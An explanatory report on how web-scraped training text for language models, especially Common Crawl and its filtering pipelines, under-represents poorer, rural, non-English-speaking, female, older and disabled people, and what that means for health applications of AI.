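# Who is missing from web-scraped training text, and what that does to language models and health applications

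## What is web-scraped training text, and what would it mean for it to represent society?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from the collection of text that developers train it on, called its *corpus*. Most of a typical corpus is writing that automated programs have copied from the public web, such as encyclopedia entries, news stories, shop listings, blogs, and forum threads. Few of the people who wrote it had a language model in mind, and many do not know that developers use their writing this way.

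People have contributed very unequally to the public web, and some have written none of it. The text and other records that a person or group leaves online, on purpose or not, form a *digital footprint*. People with large footprints are disproportionately rich, connected, educated and English-speaking. Developers now build language models into health applications, so this imbalance raises a question of *health equity*, meaning a fair opportunity for everyone to reach their best attainable health. People with small footprints may get worse answers. If they do, whether the training corpus is the cause depends on how developers make it.

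### From web page to model

Collection starts with a *crawler*, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Most developers draw at least partly on Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of crawled web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, with English usually making up nearly half of a month's crawl. The archive leaves out pages behind a login, including much of social media, and favours pages on sites that many other sites link to. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), it is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it.

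Raw crawl data is mostly unusable, so developers filter it before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for this process. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the readable text from each page's code, then discarded spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repetition. They used *language identification*, software that guesses which language a page is written in, to keep only pages with English text. These steps left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion.

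The next step was a *quality filter*, a rule or classifier that discards pages judged unfit for training. The Olmo version scores each page by how closely it resembles examples the developers picked, largely chat transcripts and question-and-answer text. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and decided how much to take from each. In one example of their method, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. To choose the balance of topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixes and used the proportions predicted to give the best test results, which sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software.

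The last step was to mix in other sources. The finished corpus has 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Web pages from the crawl make up 76% of it, academic PDFs nearly 14% and computer code about 7%. The rest is mathematical pages, scientific papers and a small amount of Wikipedia. The corpus draws on about 3.15 billion distinct crawled pages, roughly one for every eighty pages at the start. That ratio overstates how many people's writing was lost, because many of the missing pages were duplicates.

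Filtering leaves an even smaller share of web text in other languages. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for mobile phones, reports that the language filter kept 0.83% of the 2.3 billion documents in a single Common Crawl snapshot as German. Later filters and deduplication removed more than nine in ten of those German pages.

Developers first use the corpus for *pretraining*, the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text. In *post-training*, they train the model further on examples, ratings or rewards to shape how it answers. Different people supply this material, and they are also an unrepresentative group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the volunteer project OpenAssistant, where more than 13,000 people contributed conversations and ratings.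 Of the annotators, 89% identified as male, and their median age was 26. So when a finished model gives a lopsided answer, the web corpus is only one of several possible causes.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a model's training text represents society. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases of open models, which anyone can download, against a fixed set of disclosure requirements. Of these, 37 passed on corpus size, but only two passed on the corpus's make-up by language and three on its make-up by subject. Some releases that failed may have given some information, but not enough to meet the requirement. Even the 14 releases whose developers opened up their training code and data all failed on language.

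### The chain of selection

*Selection bias* is error that arises because the people or texts collected differ systematically from those left out. In a web corpus, selection happens at several stages. A person has to be online, write something in public, write it where a crawler will find it, and write it in a form that the filters keep. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), an influential early statement of the problem, argued that access, participation, crawling and filtering all favour the same dominant voices. One of its examples is older adults in the US and UK, some of whom prefer blogs to the big social platforms for discussing ageism. They write online, but a crawler is less likely to find a small blogging community with few links in or out.

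Each stage acts on whoever is left from the stage before, so the rates multiply. This table shows the effect on two groups of a million people each, using invented figures.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is online | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Writes in public, if online | 10% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Is crawled, if writing in public | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Survives filtering, if crawled | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
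| **Whole chain** | **3.6%** | **0.18%** | **20** |

The corpus includes 36,000 people from group A and 1,800 from group B. If each of them writes the same amount, A supplies 20 times as much text as B. B makes up half the population but less than 5% of the corpus, even though no single gap in the table is larger than threefold.

The arithmetic also shows how little one repair achieves. Give B the same internet access as A and change nothing else, and A still supplies 6.7 times as much text. Make the filter perfectly even-handed and the ratio falls only from 20 to 15. (The first of these assumes that newly connected people would write in public as often as those already online, which they may not.)

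The assumption that every writer produces the same amount of text is convenient but surely false, since Ziems and colleagues note that an active minority of users produces most web content. If A's writers each publish twice as much as B's, the ratio doubles to 40. The gap widens further at the mixing step if a developer repeats favoured pages several times, as the Olmo team did, and A's pages score higher.

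The rates for a real chain are much harder to find than those for an invented one. Each rate must describe only the people who passed the previous stage, and a survey of internet access in one country is hard to combine with a filter audit of another country's pages. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that what the filter for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 removed besides gibberish was "unmeasured (and thus unknown)".

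There is some direct evidence that one stage can worsen the skew of another, though it comes from captioned images, not plain text. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches its caption, on a large pool of scraped image-text pairs. The filter changed the demographic make-up of the pool in a pattern the study calls "exclusion amplification". The cause is less certain. Pages about some groups may come more often from websites that caption images well, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep groups at different rates.

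### Writing, being written about, and being described accurately

The chain counts authors, but a group can also appear in a corpus because other people write about it, and their descriptions may or may not be accurate. A farming community with no internet connection may have written nothing on the public web and still appear in thousands of aid reports, news features and journal articles. Some of these will describe the community carefully and correctly, while others will mention it only when there is a famine.

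A model can also connect text about a group with that group more easily than text written by its members. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) points out that web pages rarely record their authors' demographics. A phrase such as "the Asian person" usually marks writing about Asian people, and an outsider is at least as likely as an insider to have written it. The study compared answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with what members of various groups wrote about themselves and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them. In many cases, GPT-4's answers were closer to the imitations. As an explanation, the paper hypothesizes that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders remark on most, such as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, but the comparison could not test this.

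Plentiful coverage can therefore also do harm. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite work on disability by Hutchinson and colleagues, which found that texts about mental illness disproportionately discuss gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction. A model trained on such texts gets plenty of material on mental illness but little on ordinary cases, because nobody writes about most of them. Conversely, and importantly for medicine, good clinical research can describe a population accurately even if hardly anyone in it has published anything. Counting authors alone would miss both cases.

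### Representative of what?

*What's in the Box?* (2021), an early study of hateful and sexual content in Common Crawl, notes that the archive over-represents avid internet users, who tend to be younger, English-speaking and from developed countries. The paper raises this point when considering the defence that the web reflects what society says, good and bad. Even a corpus that accurately records what is said online can therefore represent the population poorly.

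"Representative" has more than one meaning, even in statistics. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes two that people often confuse. A dataset can be a *miniature*, which matches the population's proportions, or it can have *coverage*, which requires only that every relevant group be present, in whatever proportion. In the paper's review of 108 papers introducing datasets at a leading machine-learning conference, 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to the miniature.

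A third idea is that representativeness depends on how a sample is drawn. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces this idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 helped to establish that a survey can sample some groups far more heavily than others and still be representative, provided the surveyor knows each person's chance of inclusion and can weight the answers accordingly. Web text fails this test more badly than it fails the others. Nobody knows the probability that a given person's words will enter a corpus, and because pages seldom identify their authors, nobody can reweight the corpus person by person. Collecting more text does not solve the problem. The pollster George Gallup similarly criticized the *Literary Digest* for relying on the number of replies to its election poll, which failed in 1936.

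Suppose developers did want a miniature. They would still have to decide what it should be a miniature of, and the obvious candidates disagree:

- **People.** Each person counts once. This sounds fair, but text comes in languages, and many people use one language at home and another at the clinic.
- **Speakers.** Counting speakers deals with that, at the price of counting a bilingual person twice. It also hides differences within a language: a corpus could have the right amount of English and take nearly all of it from two countries.
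- **Likely users.** This matches the corpus to the people who will ask the questions. It is also circular, because people whom a tool serves badly stop using it and so drop out of the target.
- **Health need.** For a medical application it seems natural to give most weight to those with the most illness. But they are often old or poor, with small footprints, and their illnesses may be badly recorded too.

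A region might have 10% of the world's people, 3% of a health chatbot's users and 25% of the deaths from the diseases the chatbot covers (these figures are also invented). The region's share of a corpus can match only one of these percentages. It is also unclear whether that share should count text that the region's people write or text about their health. These choices are partly moral, so counting web pages cannot settle them.

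### Why a corpus need not be a mirror

There is a good argument that matching proportions is the wrong aim anyway. What people need from a model is that it works for them, and this depends on how much a model gains from each extra piece of data about a group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, worked this out for classifiers, which are models that sort things into categories or predict a label. They assume that the error for a group is roughly

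σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from that group and n is the number from everyone. The first term is error that only the group's own data can reduce. The second shrinks with data from anybody, and δ never goes away. The exponents p and q set how fast the gains come.

The mix with the lowest average error across the whole population gives each group a share of the data proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. If σ is the same for all groups and p is 1, the group's share of the data is proportional to the square root of γ. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then supply 25% of the data, because the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are in the ratio 1 to 3. A sample that matched the population's proportions would give a higher average error, because the thousandth example from a small group improves the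 model more than the nine-thousandth from a large one. The calculation minimises only average error and makes no appeal to fairness.

The 25% is only an illustration. The same formula gives 19% if p is 0.5, which is close to what Rolf and colleagues estimated for one of their image datasets. The exponents in their data also often differed between groups, which breaks the formula's assumptions. Their experiments on five datasets support a looser version of the claim. Average error changed very little across a wide middle range of mixes, while error for particular groups could change a lot. On the two image tasks, average error rose steeply once a group was nearly absent from the training data. With skin-lesion photographs, that happened when patients aged 55 and over made up less than about a fifth of the training set.

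The second term in the formula matters just as much for people with little data of their own, because it allows other people's data to help them. How much it helps varied by task. The total amount of data mattered a good deal for predicting book review ratings, but almost only the group's own examples mattered for sorting pictures of animals and vehicles. Medicine plausibly includes both knowledge that carries over between groups and knowledge that is specific to one. Insulin works the same way everywhere, so a model can learn about it from text by strangers. But it can learn what people in a given district call a symptom, what they eat and which drugs the local clinic stocks only if somebody has written these things down about that district.

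Chasalow and Levy describe a similar disagreement among epidemiologists. One side holds that representative samples are essential for opinion polls and public-health work but are not a reasonable aim for studies of how nature works. The other side defends the scientific value of describing particular populations. A general-purpose language model has to be useful both for describing particular populations and for explaining how nature works, and it is trained on one corpus for both.

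Even training text that matched society exactly would not establish whether a model serves people well. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, argues that a sample can represent its source population perfectly and still reveal nothing about how the model performs in a different one. Finding that out requires testing the model on that population. The results of Rolf and colleagues are also hard to apply to web text. They worked with small classifiers and data in which every example carried a group label, so they could set the mix of groups as they liked. A developer can raise the share of Swahili pages or of pages from Kenyan websites, but has no equivalent way to raise the share of pages by people who left school at twelve.

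## Who writes the public text of the web, and who is left out?

People have to be online before they can write on the public web, and about a quarter of the world's population is not. ITU (2026), the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates in *Facts and Figures 2026* that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The gaps between groups differ greatly in size:

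| Groups compared | More connected | Less connected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income and low-income countries | 93% | 32% | 2.9 |
| Urban and rural residents | 82% | 63% | 1.3 |
| People aged 15 to 24 and everyone else | 86% | 74% | 1.2 |
| Men and women | 79% | 74% | 1.1 |

National income matters far more than the other factors, and its ratio is close to the threefold gap in access assumed in the invented table above. The other ratios are averages over the whole world, so the gaps in particular countries can be much wider. Multiplying the ratios would not give a valid estimate of access for, say, a rural woman in a poor country, because the rows overlap, with rural people living disproportionately in poorer countries. The age row also gives little information about older people, who have the most illness, because it groups them with children and the middle-aged.

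Lack of network coverage explains only a small part of this. About 97% of people live where there is at least a 3G mobile network, so at least 21% of the world's population is offline despite having coverage. Cost is one likely reason. The median price of a basic mobile data plan is 1.2% of average national income per person worldwide, but 6.1% in the least developed countries, compared with a widely used affordability target of 2%. High earners pull up average income, so a plan takes an even larger share of most people's income in those countries. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

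People in low-income countries who do connect often have slower and more limited service. 5G networks cover 4% of people in these countries, compared with 86% in high-income ones, and the average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 GB of data a month, compared with 20 GB. A small data allowance probably discourages the long sessions of reading and checking that go into an encyclopedia article, though it would not stop anyone from posting on a forum, because text takes up very little data.

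### Most people who are online publish little

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 adults and found that only 49% of the country's adult social media users actively post, share or comment (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). Some of them only pass on what others have made, so the proportion who write something of their own is presumably lower.

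For *The Participation Divide*, Hargittai and Walejko (2008) gave a paper questionnaire in 2007 to a diverse group of over a thousand first-year students at the University of Illinois, Chicago. They asked whether the students made poetry or fiction, artistic photographs, music or video, and whether they shared it online. Whether students made creative work was related to how much schooling their parents had. Men and women were equally likely to make it, but men were more likely to share it. The gap was widest for video, which 40% of the men and 15% of the women had shared.

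Hargittai (2008), in *Gender differences in sharing creative content online*, adds that sex no longer predicted sharing once the analysis controlled for online skill. Years of internet use, frequency of use and number of places to get online did not explain the gap. Skill is therefore a plausible explanation, though Hargittai had no data on other possible reasons, such as women worrying more about privacy or criticism. The survey also counted private sharing, so these figures overstate how many students published to the open web.

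*The digital production gap* (Schradie, 2011) compared how American adults with different levels of education took part in ten online activities, including running a website, blogging and posting in discussion forums. It used data from 17 surveys of more than 41,000 people between 2000 and 2008. *New study finds elite viewpoints dominate online content* (Anwar, 2011) summarizes the results. College graduates were 1.5 times as likely as high school graduates to blog, twice as likely to post photos and videos, and three times as likely to post a rating or comment. Fewer than 10% of the population took part in most of the activities. The class gap appeared in all ten and persisted among people who were already online.

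British data gave a different picture. In 2013 Blank used a 2010 survey to sort online content into skilled, social and entertainment, and political types, and found that elites had an advantage only in political content. Schradie replied in *The digital production gap in Great Britain* that Blank had confused internet activities with content and had misread how class leads to inequality. Schradie also gave reasons why the British and American results might differ, including the countries, the years, the respondents' ages and, probably most important here, the samples, since Blank studied internet users while the American work covered the general population.

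An analysis of internet users alone will tend to find less inequality, because it leaves out the first stage of selection, which is who gets online. This approach suits a study of the step from access to authorship, but working out whose writing ends up in a corpus requires including people who are offline. Much of social media is behind a login, where Common Crawl does not go, so equality in social posts would do little to even out a training corpus compared with equality in the writing people put on open websites.

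*The Gendered Digital Production Gap*, which uses national survey data from the United States, also found differences between men and women in five of six content-creation activities. Women were more likely to consume online content and men to produce it. The gap was wider among people with more education, so a lack of schooling does not seem to explain why women produce less.

These surveys all predate most of the video apps and much of the move to smartphones. They also count people who have ever done an activity, which is a poor guide to how much each person writes.

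### How a few people come to write most of a site

A hypothetical forum has 1,000 members, half of them women. Nine hundred members only read. Ninety post twice a month, and half of these are women. The remaining ten post five times a day, and two of them are women.

In a 30-day month, the ninety occasional posters write 180 posts and the ten regulars write 1,500, so 1% of the forum's members write 89% of the text. Women write 23% of all the text, although they are half of the members and 47 of the 100 people who post. A survey of the members, or of everyone who posted that month, would miss this skew, which would show up only in a count of who wrote each post.

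Chance can also affect the habits of such a small group. If one of the two prolific women left, women's share of the text would fall from 23% to 16%.

Wikipedia shows how steeply participation can fall off. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report that people have viewed its articles about 508 million times a day over the past decade. More than 15 million registered users have edited the English edition at least once, but only about 270,000, or roughly 2% of them, have done so in the past 30 days. They make up 45% of the little over 600,000 account holders who edited Wikipedia in any language during that time.

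### Wikipedia's editors

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, surveys active editors about every two years. *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that recruits students and academics to write for the site, reports that 80% of editors worldwide in the 2024 survey identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse (people could choose more than one answer). Women's share has hardly changed since the 2021 survey, when it was 15%, according to Wiki Education's *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (2021). The true imbalance may be somewhat smaller. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper run by Wikipedia volunteers, briefly examined data from a separate survey and found a more even ratio, but it did not weight the data to correct for who had replied.

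Most of the gender imbalance among Wikipedia's editors arises after people get online. If the world has equal numbers of men and women, ITU's figures imply that men make up about 52% of internet users. They make up about 63% of Wikipedia's readers, according to a 2023 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, and 80% of its editors. The three figures come from different years and methods, and a survey of editors includes only those willing to answer, so the differences between them are approximate.

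Wikipedia's editors also differ from the general population in race and education. Black Americans are 14.2% of the US population but 3% of the country's Wikipedia editors, and Hispanic Americans are 19.5% of the population but 3.2% of editors. Worldwide, 85% of contributors had studied beyond secondary school, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018). The most active editors reported more education, on average, than the less active ones, so highly educated people probably write an even larger share of the text than their share of editors.

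Editors' interests affect what they cover. The most edited article on English Wikipedia, with more than 59,000 revisions, is a list of staff at the wrestling company WWE, although lists like this need constant updating anyway. The effect is easier to interpret in biographies, about 20% of which are about women, up from less than 16% a decade earlier.

Volunteers produced that increase by setting out to write the missing articles, while women's share of editors stayed flat. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews research that followed university faculty from 2014 to 2024 and found that the gap has reversed in biology, where female professors are now more likely than male ones to have a Wikipedia biography. A group can therefore become better covered without writing more itself. This is easier for professors, whose careers leave plenty of published sources for an editor to cite,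 than for traditional midwives, whose careers usually don't.

### Languages and places on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has over 66 million articles in 342 languages, including around 7 million in English. The second-largest edition by article count is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. At the start of 2025 it had 6.1 million articles, twice as many as the German edition, despite having relatively few active users. This is largely because of Lsjbot, a program built by the linguist Sverker Johansson that creates articles in Cebuano and Swedish. The Cebuano edition grew from almost nothing in 2010 to 5.3 million articles in 2020.

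Cebuano ranks among the top languages by number of Wikipedia articles, but programs filled in many of them from databases. A developer who counts such pages in a corpus could overestimate how much Cebuano speakers have written. These pages contain little of how Cebuano speakers talk about their lives or their health.

Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but its Wikipedia ranks 25th in page views. Mandarin, the second most spoken, ranks eighth, partly because China has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since April 2019. People there can use a similar site called Baidu Baike, so a population with a small presence on Wikipedia may still write a lot elsewhere.

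An article's language is also only a rough guide to where its editors live. English-speaking editors live in many countries, so an English article about a town in Uganda could be written by someone who lives there or by someone in Ohio who has never visited. An article count for Uganda would be the same in both cases. To find out which places have articles written mainly by outsiders, a researcher has to know where each article's subject and editors are, and weight the edits by how much text each one added. Bots complicate this weighting because they make nearly 40% of all edits, many of them small repairs such as fixing a link.

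### Reddit's users, and where everyone else is

Reddit is a collection of discussion forums, most of which anyone can read without an account. Pew Research Center, a US research organization, asked 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026 which platforms they ever use. The table compares use of Reddit with use of three other platforms among some of the groups surveyed.

| Share of US adults who ever use it | Reddit | Facebook | WhatsApp | TikTok |
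|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 12% | 67% | 26% | 43% |
| College graduates | 36% | 70% | 43% | 28% |
| Income under $30,000 | 16% | 69% | 25% | 44% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 36% | 70% | 40% | 29% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 40% | 69% | 37% | 65% |
| Ages 65 and over | 6% | 59% | 20% | 11% |
| Rural | 16% | 76% | 22% | 38% |
| Urban | 27% | 67% | 44% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 70% | 56% | 53% |
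| White | 25% | 71% | 24% | 30% |

College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who did not go past high school, and young adults are nearly seven times as likely as people over 65. The difference between men (27%) and women (23%) is small. Reddit's skew is therefore quite different from Wikipedia's, but combining the two sites would not cancel it out, because both draw heavily on educated people.

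Facebook's users come much closer to matching the population. The share of Americans who use it hardly varies with education or income, and is higher in rural areas than in cities. But Facebook is largely closed to crawlers, because much of what people write there is behind a login or visible only to friends. So of the two platforms where Americans write to each other at length, crawlers can more easily read the one whose users are younger, richer and better educated.

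These figures cover only the United States, and they count everyone who ever uses a platform, including people who only read. If Reddit resembles the imaginary forum above, the people who write most of it may differ a good deal from its users as a whole, and a survey of this kind would not show those differences. Developers also treat links shared on Reddit as a sign of quality, so its users influence more of a corpus than the text they write.

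### Online every day, but outside the text

A person can spend hours a day online and leave almost nothing that a text crawler would save. Video is the clearest example, because speech enters a text corpus only if somebody transcribes it. TikTok is the only one of the four platforms that people with less education use more than graduates do, by 43% to 28%. Someone who explains in a video how she manages her diabetes has published useful health information, but a corpus built from web pages will usually miss it.

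Messaging apps take conversations out of public view. More than half of Hispanic adults in the US use WhatsApp, compared with about a quarter of White adults. WhatsApp users may still write as much elsewhere, and graduates use it more than non-graduates do. But families send each other a lot of advice about sick children in private messages, which web crawlers can't collect.

People can choose not to leave a lasting record even on open platforms. Ofcom found that 49% of adults worried that their online posts could cause them problems in the future, up from 43% a year earlier. In long interviews with about 20 people whom the regulator follows over time, some had stopped posting and others preferred posts that soon disappear. People with a stigmatized illness, an abusive partner or an uncertain immigration status have more to lose from being identified. Someone may post freely about football,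 for example, but never mention having HIV. Public writing about such lives therefore probably comes disproportionately from people who could bear the risk.

People can also be left out because of the language they speak. A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text for training, however many people speak it. Ta and Turner Lee (2023), in *How language gaps constrain generative AI development*, note that only a few hundred of the world's more than 7,000 languages appear online. They argue that speakers of the others have less access to digital services and so leave smaller digital footprints. They argue the same about speakers of nonstandard varieties, such as African American Vernacular English.

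Lack of internet access explains only part of the gap. Some languages are mainly spoken, and their speakers learned to read and write in a different one. A nurse may speak such a language with patients all day and then post online in French. The nurse's posts could enter a corpus, but the words that patients use for their symptoms would not. Better internet service alone would not change this, because people would still need a standard way to write the language and a reason to write it in public.

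Disability can have a similar effect. Some people find typing slow or painful, and some websites do not work properly with screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. People who face these barriers may rely on voice messages and calls and write very little. Others with the same condition may write a great deal because the internet is the easiest way for them to meet people. So there is too little text by disabled people, and what exists comes disproportionately from those whose disability, equipment and confidence allow them to write.

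*Are we all online content creators now?*, a review of surveys, groups the causes of unequal content creation into motivation, access, skills and usage. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. For example, a cheaper data plan helps people who cannot afford to connect, but not those who stay silent out of fear.

### Writers with more than their share

Some authors are far more visible on the web than their numbers would suggest, and many of the most visible are organizations. Companies have paid staff, a reason to publish and a budget for promotion. Marketers write pages to rank highly in search engines, and they seek links from other sites for the same purpose. Common Crawl favours pages on well-linked sites, so this marketing can also make a page more likely to enter a training corpus.

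Health conditions that somebody can make money from get the most text on the web. A chain of cosmetic clinics might publish hundreds of pages about hair transplants, one for each city and each question a customer could ask, while its patients might write a few dozen reviews in total. Nobody has the same commercial motive to write about river blindness, which mostly affects people with little money to spend.

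Some of the people Ofcom interviewed ran small retail businesses on Facebook or sold goods semi-professionally on online marketplaces. Such selling adds product descriptions to the web but little information about the sellers.

Commercial and bot-made pages also make it harder to work out a population's share of a corpus. The usual method compares a group's share of people with its share of text, but a drug company's website has no age or sex, and its author may be a team, an agency or a program. Part of every web corpus therefore belongs to no demographic group, and most of the people who commissioned that part are in business.

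### Is the gap closing on its own?

The number of people offline is falling, and an optimist could argue that these gaps will close because people who come online will soon write as much as everyone else.

ITU (2025) found that the gaps in internet use between urban and rural areas and between young and old were narrowing, though it saw too little progress between men and women in some regions. A year later, it put the ratio of women to men using the internet at 0.94, an improvement. The pace of change is harder to judge because ITU revises its estimates as better data arrive. It put the share of people online in low-income countries at 23% in its 2025 edition and 32% in its 2026 edition, but revisions may account for some of that rise. Over the same two editions, the figure for urban residents fell from 85% to 82%, which probably reflects revisions rather than a real drop in use.

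The second half has much less support. Women's access has improved, but their share of Wikipedia's editors has stayed at about one in seven. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that Reddit use grew from 18% of American adults in 2021 to 26% in 2025, yet the large difference by education remained in the 2026 survey. The civil-society project CADE reports in *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion* that basic digital skills are widespread but content-creation skills are developing slowly.

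There is also a reason to expect authorship to lag behind access. The people who connect last tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling, and the surveys above suggest that such people publish less. Suppose that 30% of a country is online and 10% of those users write in public, which makes 3% of the population. Access then doubles to 60%, but only 4% of the newcomers write. Writers now make up 4.2% of the population. Access has risen by 100% and authorship by 40%, and the share of internet users who write has dropped from 10% to 7%. (The figures are invented, and a country where newcomers took to blogging would look quite different.)

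Newcomers are also coming online when people may be writing less in public. Ofcom found that 61% of UK social media users actively posted, shared or commented in 2024, compared with 49% in its latest survey, but it changed its methods and treats the trend as only indicative. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, argues in the essay *Wikipedia at 25* that the internet is booming while Wikipedia is not. Developers also train on many years of archived pages, so text from when far fewer people were online remains in the training data long after access has improved.

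The optimist has a stronger case if the goal is enough text for each group rather than an equal share. The formula from Rolf and colleagues implies that a language could gain a great deal by going from ten thousand good pages to a million, even if English grew faster over the same years.

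## Which pages does a crawler collect, and how uneven is the result?

People who publish on the open web still depend on a crawler to find their pages. Most language model developers rely on Common Crawl, an organization of about 18 people, for at least part of their crawling. The Common Crawl archive for October 2026 contains 2.16 billion pages. The organization knows of many more addresses than it can visit in a month, so it needs a way to choose among them.

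### How Common Crawl chooses pages

A crawl starts from a list of known addresses, called seeds. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, downloads those pages and follows their links to find more. It also reads sitemaps, lists of pages that website owners publish for search engines. Smaller crawls search only for new addresses. Common Crawl describes one that followed links up to six steps from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, and that also started from 2 million pages in 130 less-represented languages.

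CCBot does not log in to websites, and it obeys *robots.txt*, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Facebook and the *New York Times* use this file to block CCBot from most or all of their pages.

The Mozilla Foundation, which interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer, reports that Common Crawl had about 25 billion addresses in its database in August 2023. A single crawl at that time collected three to five billion addresses. To choose them, Common Crawl scores each domain (a site's registered name, such as example.org) by how well other sites link to it, then adds points for addresses it has never visited or has not visited for some time. Even so, about half of the addresses in each crawl are ones it has fetched before.

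The score also determines how many of a domain's addresses the crawler samples, as the engineer Sebastian Nagel explained in a reply to Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list. A bigger crawl would include lower-ranked domains, but the director told the Mozilla Foundation that a crawl ten times the size would collect more junk. Common Crawl therefore treats a low rank as a sign of low quality, which is often right for spam but may be wrong for a good site that few people link to.

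### What the score rewards

The score is called *harmonic centrality*. Common Crawl defines it as

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), added up over every u ≠ v

where v is the site whose score we want, u is each other site in turn, and d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between them. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and so on.

In a hypothetical web of six sites whose links all work in both directions, a national health portal links to four neighbours. One of these, a regional newspaper, also links to a district clinic's website, which has no other links. The portal is one step from its four neighbours and two steps from the clinic, so it scores 4 + 1/2 = 4.5. The clinic is one step from the newspaper, two from the portal and three from each of the other three neighbours, so it scores 1 + 1/2 + 3 × 1/3 = 2.5. If the portal added a direct link to the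 clinic, the clinic's score would rise to 3.5 without any change to its own pages.

On the real web, most links go one way, and only links that lead towards a site raise its score. If the clinic linked to the newspaper but the newspaper did not link back, the clinic would score zero.

Common Crawl prefers this measure to PageRank, the formula that Google made famous, because it is harder to manipulate. Spammers try to make sites look important by building link farms, which are groups of sites that link to each other. Ten sites that link to one another but receive no links from outside score only 9 each, while a site that 100 million others can reach in four links scores 25 million from those sites alone. But a small community of real bloggers who mostly read each other can score as low as a link farm. The older adults from the first section who discuss ageism on little-known blogs may be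 in this position.

One link from a well-connected site would raise their scores greatly. If it put a blog five links away from those 100 million sites, the blog would score at least 20 million. Isolation therefore lowers a site's score much more than distance does. But the page budget depends on rank, so a modest difference in score could still put a site far down the list if millions of others score about the same.

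The Mozilla Foundation concludes that the crawl is less likely to include domains related to digitally marginalized communities. This is a reasonable inference from the method, but the Foundation used interviews and documents and did not count the missing sites.

The page budget also limits the largest sites. Highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in Common Crawl's page counts because the crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids overloading servers (Common Crawl, 2024). It never copies all of Wikipedia, for example, but it could save every page of a clinic's 40-page site. Developers also combine many crawls (the Olmo team used 104), which gives a site near the ranking cut-off many chances to be included. This helps little if a site always ranks far below the cut-off.

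The crawler also favours English more directly. Some websites choose which language to show from a visitor's location or browser settings. Common Crawl runs CCBot from computers in the United States and has set it to request English content. *Request Details* (2026) shows a CCBot request from July 2026 that came from a US address and listed American English as its first preference. Common Crawl's engineer told the Mozilla Foundation that a site with several languages may therefore send the crawler its English version. A Kenyan clinic that publishes every page in Swahili and English might then appear in the archive only in English.

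### Where the pages come from

Common Crawl has described its focus as the USA and the Western world "for now". Its official statistics group pages by domain ending, such as .ke for Kenya, which gives a rough idea of how strong that focus is. The table compares Common Crawl's figures for early 2026 with rounded shares of the world's population.

| Domain ending | Share of pages | Share of world population |
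|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.61% | 19% |
| Asia | 8.89% | 59% |
| Europe | 29.70% | 9% |
| South America | 2.97% | 5% |
| North America | 1.59% | 7% |
| Oceania | 1.48% | 0.6% |
| .com and .net | 44.95% | – |
| .org, .edu, .gov, .mil and others | 9.82% | – |

European domain endings have a share of pages about three times Europe's share of the world's population, while African endings have a share about a thirtieth of Africa's. The Czech ending, .cz, alone has 1.10% of pages, nearly twice as many as all the African endings together.

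The table's figure for North America, less than 2% of the web, is implausibly low, which is a reason to treat the table with caution. Most American sites use endings such as .com, which anyone in the world can register, so they cannot be assigned to a region in the table.

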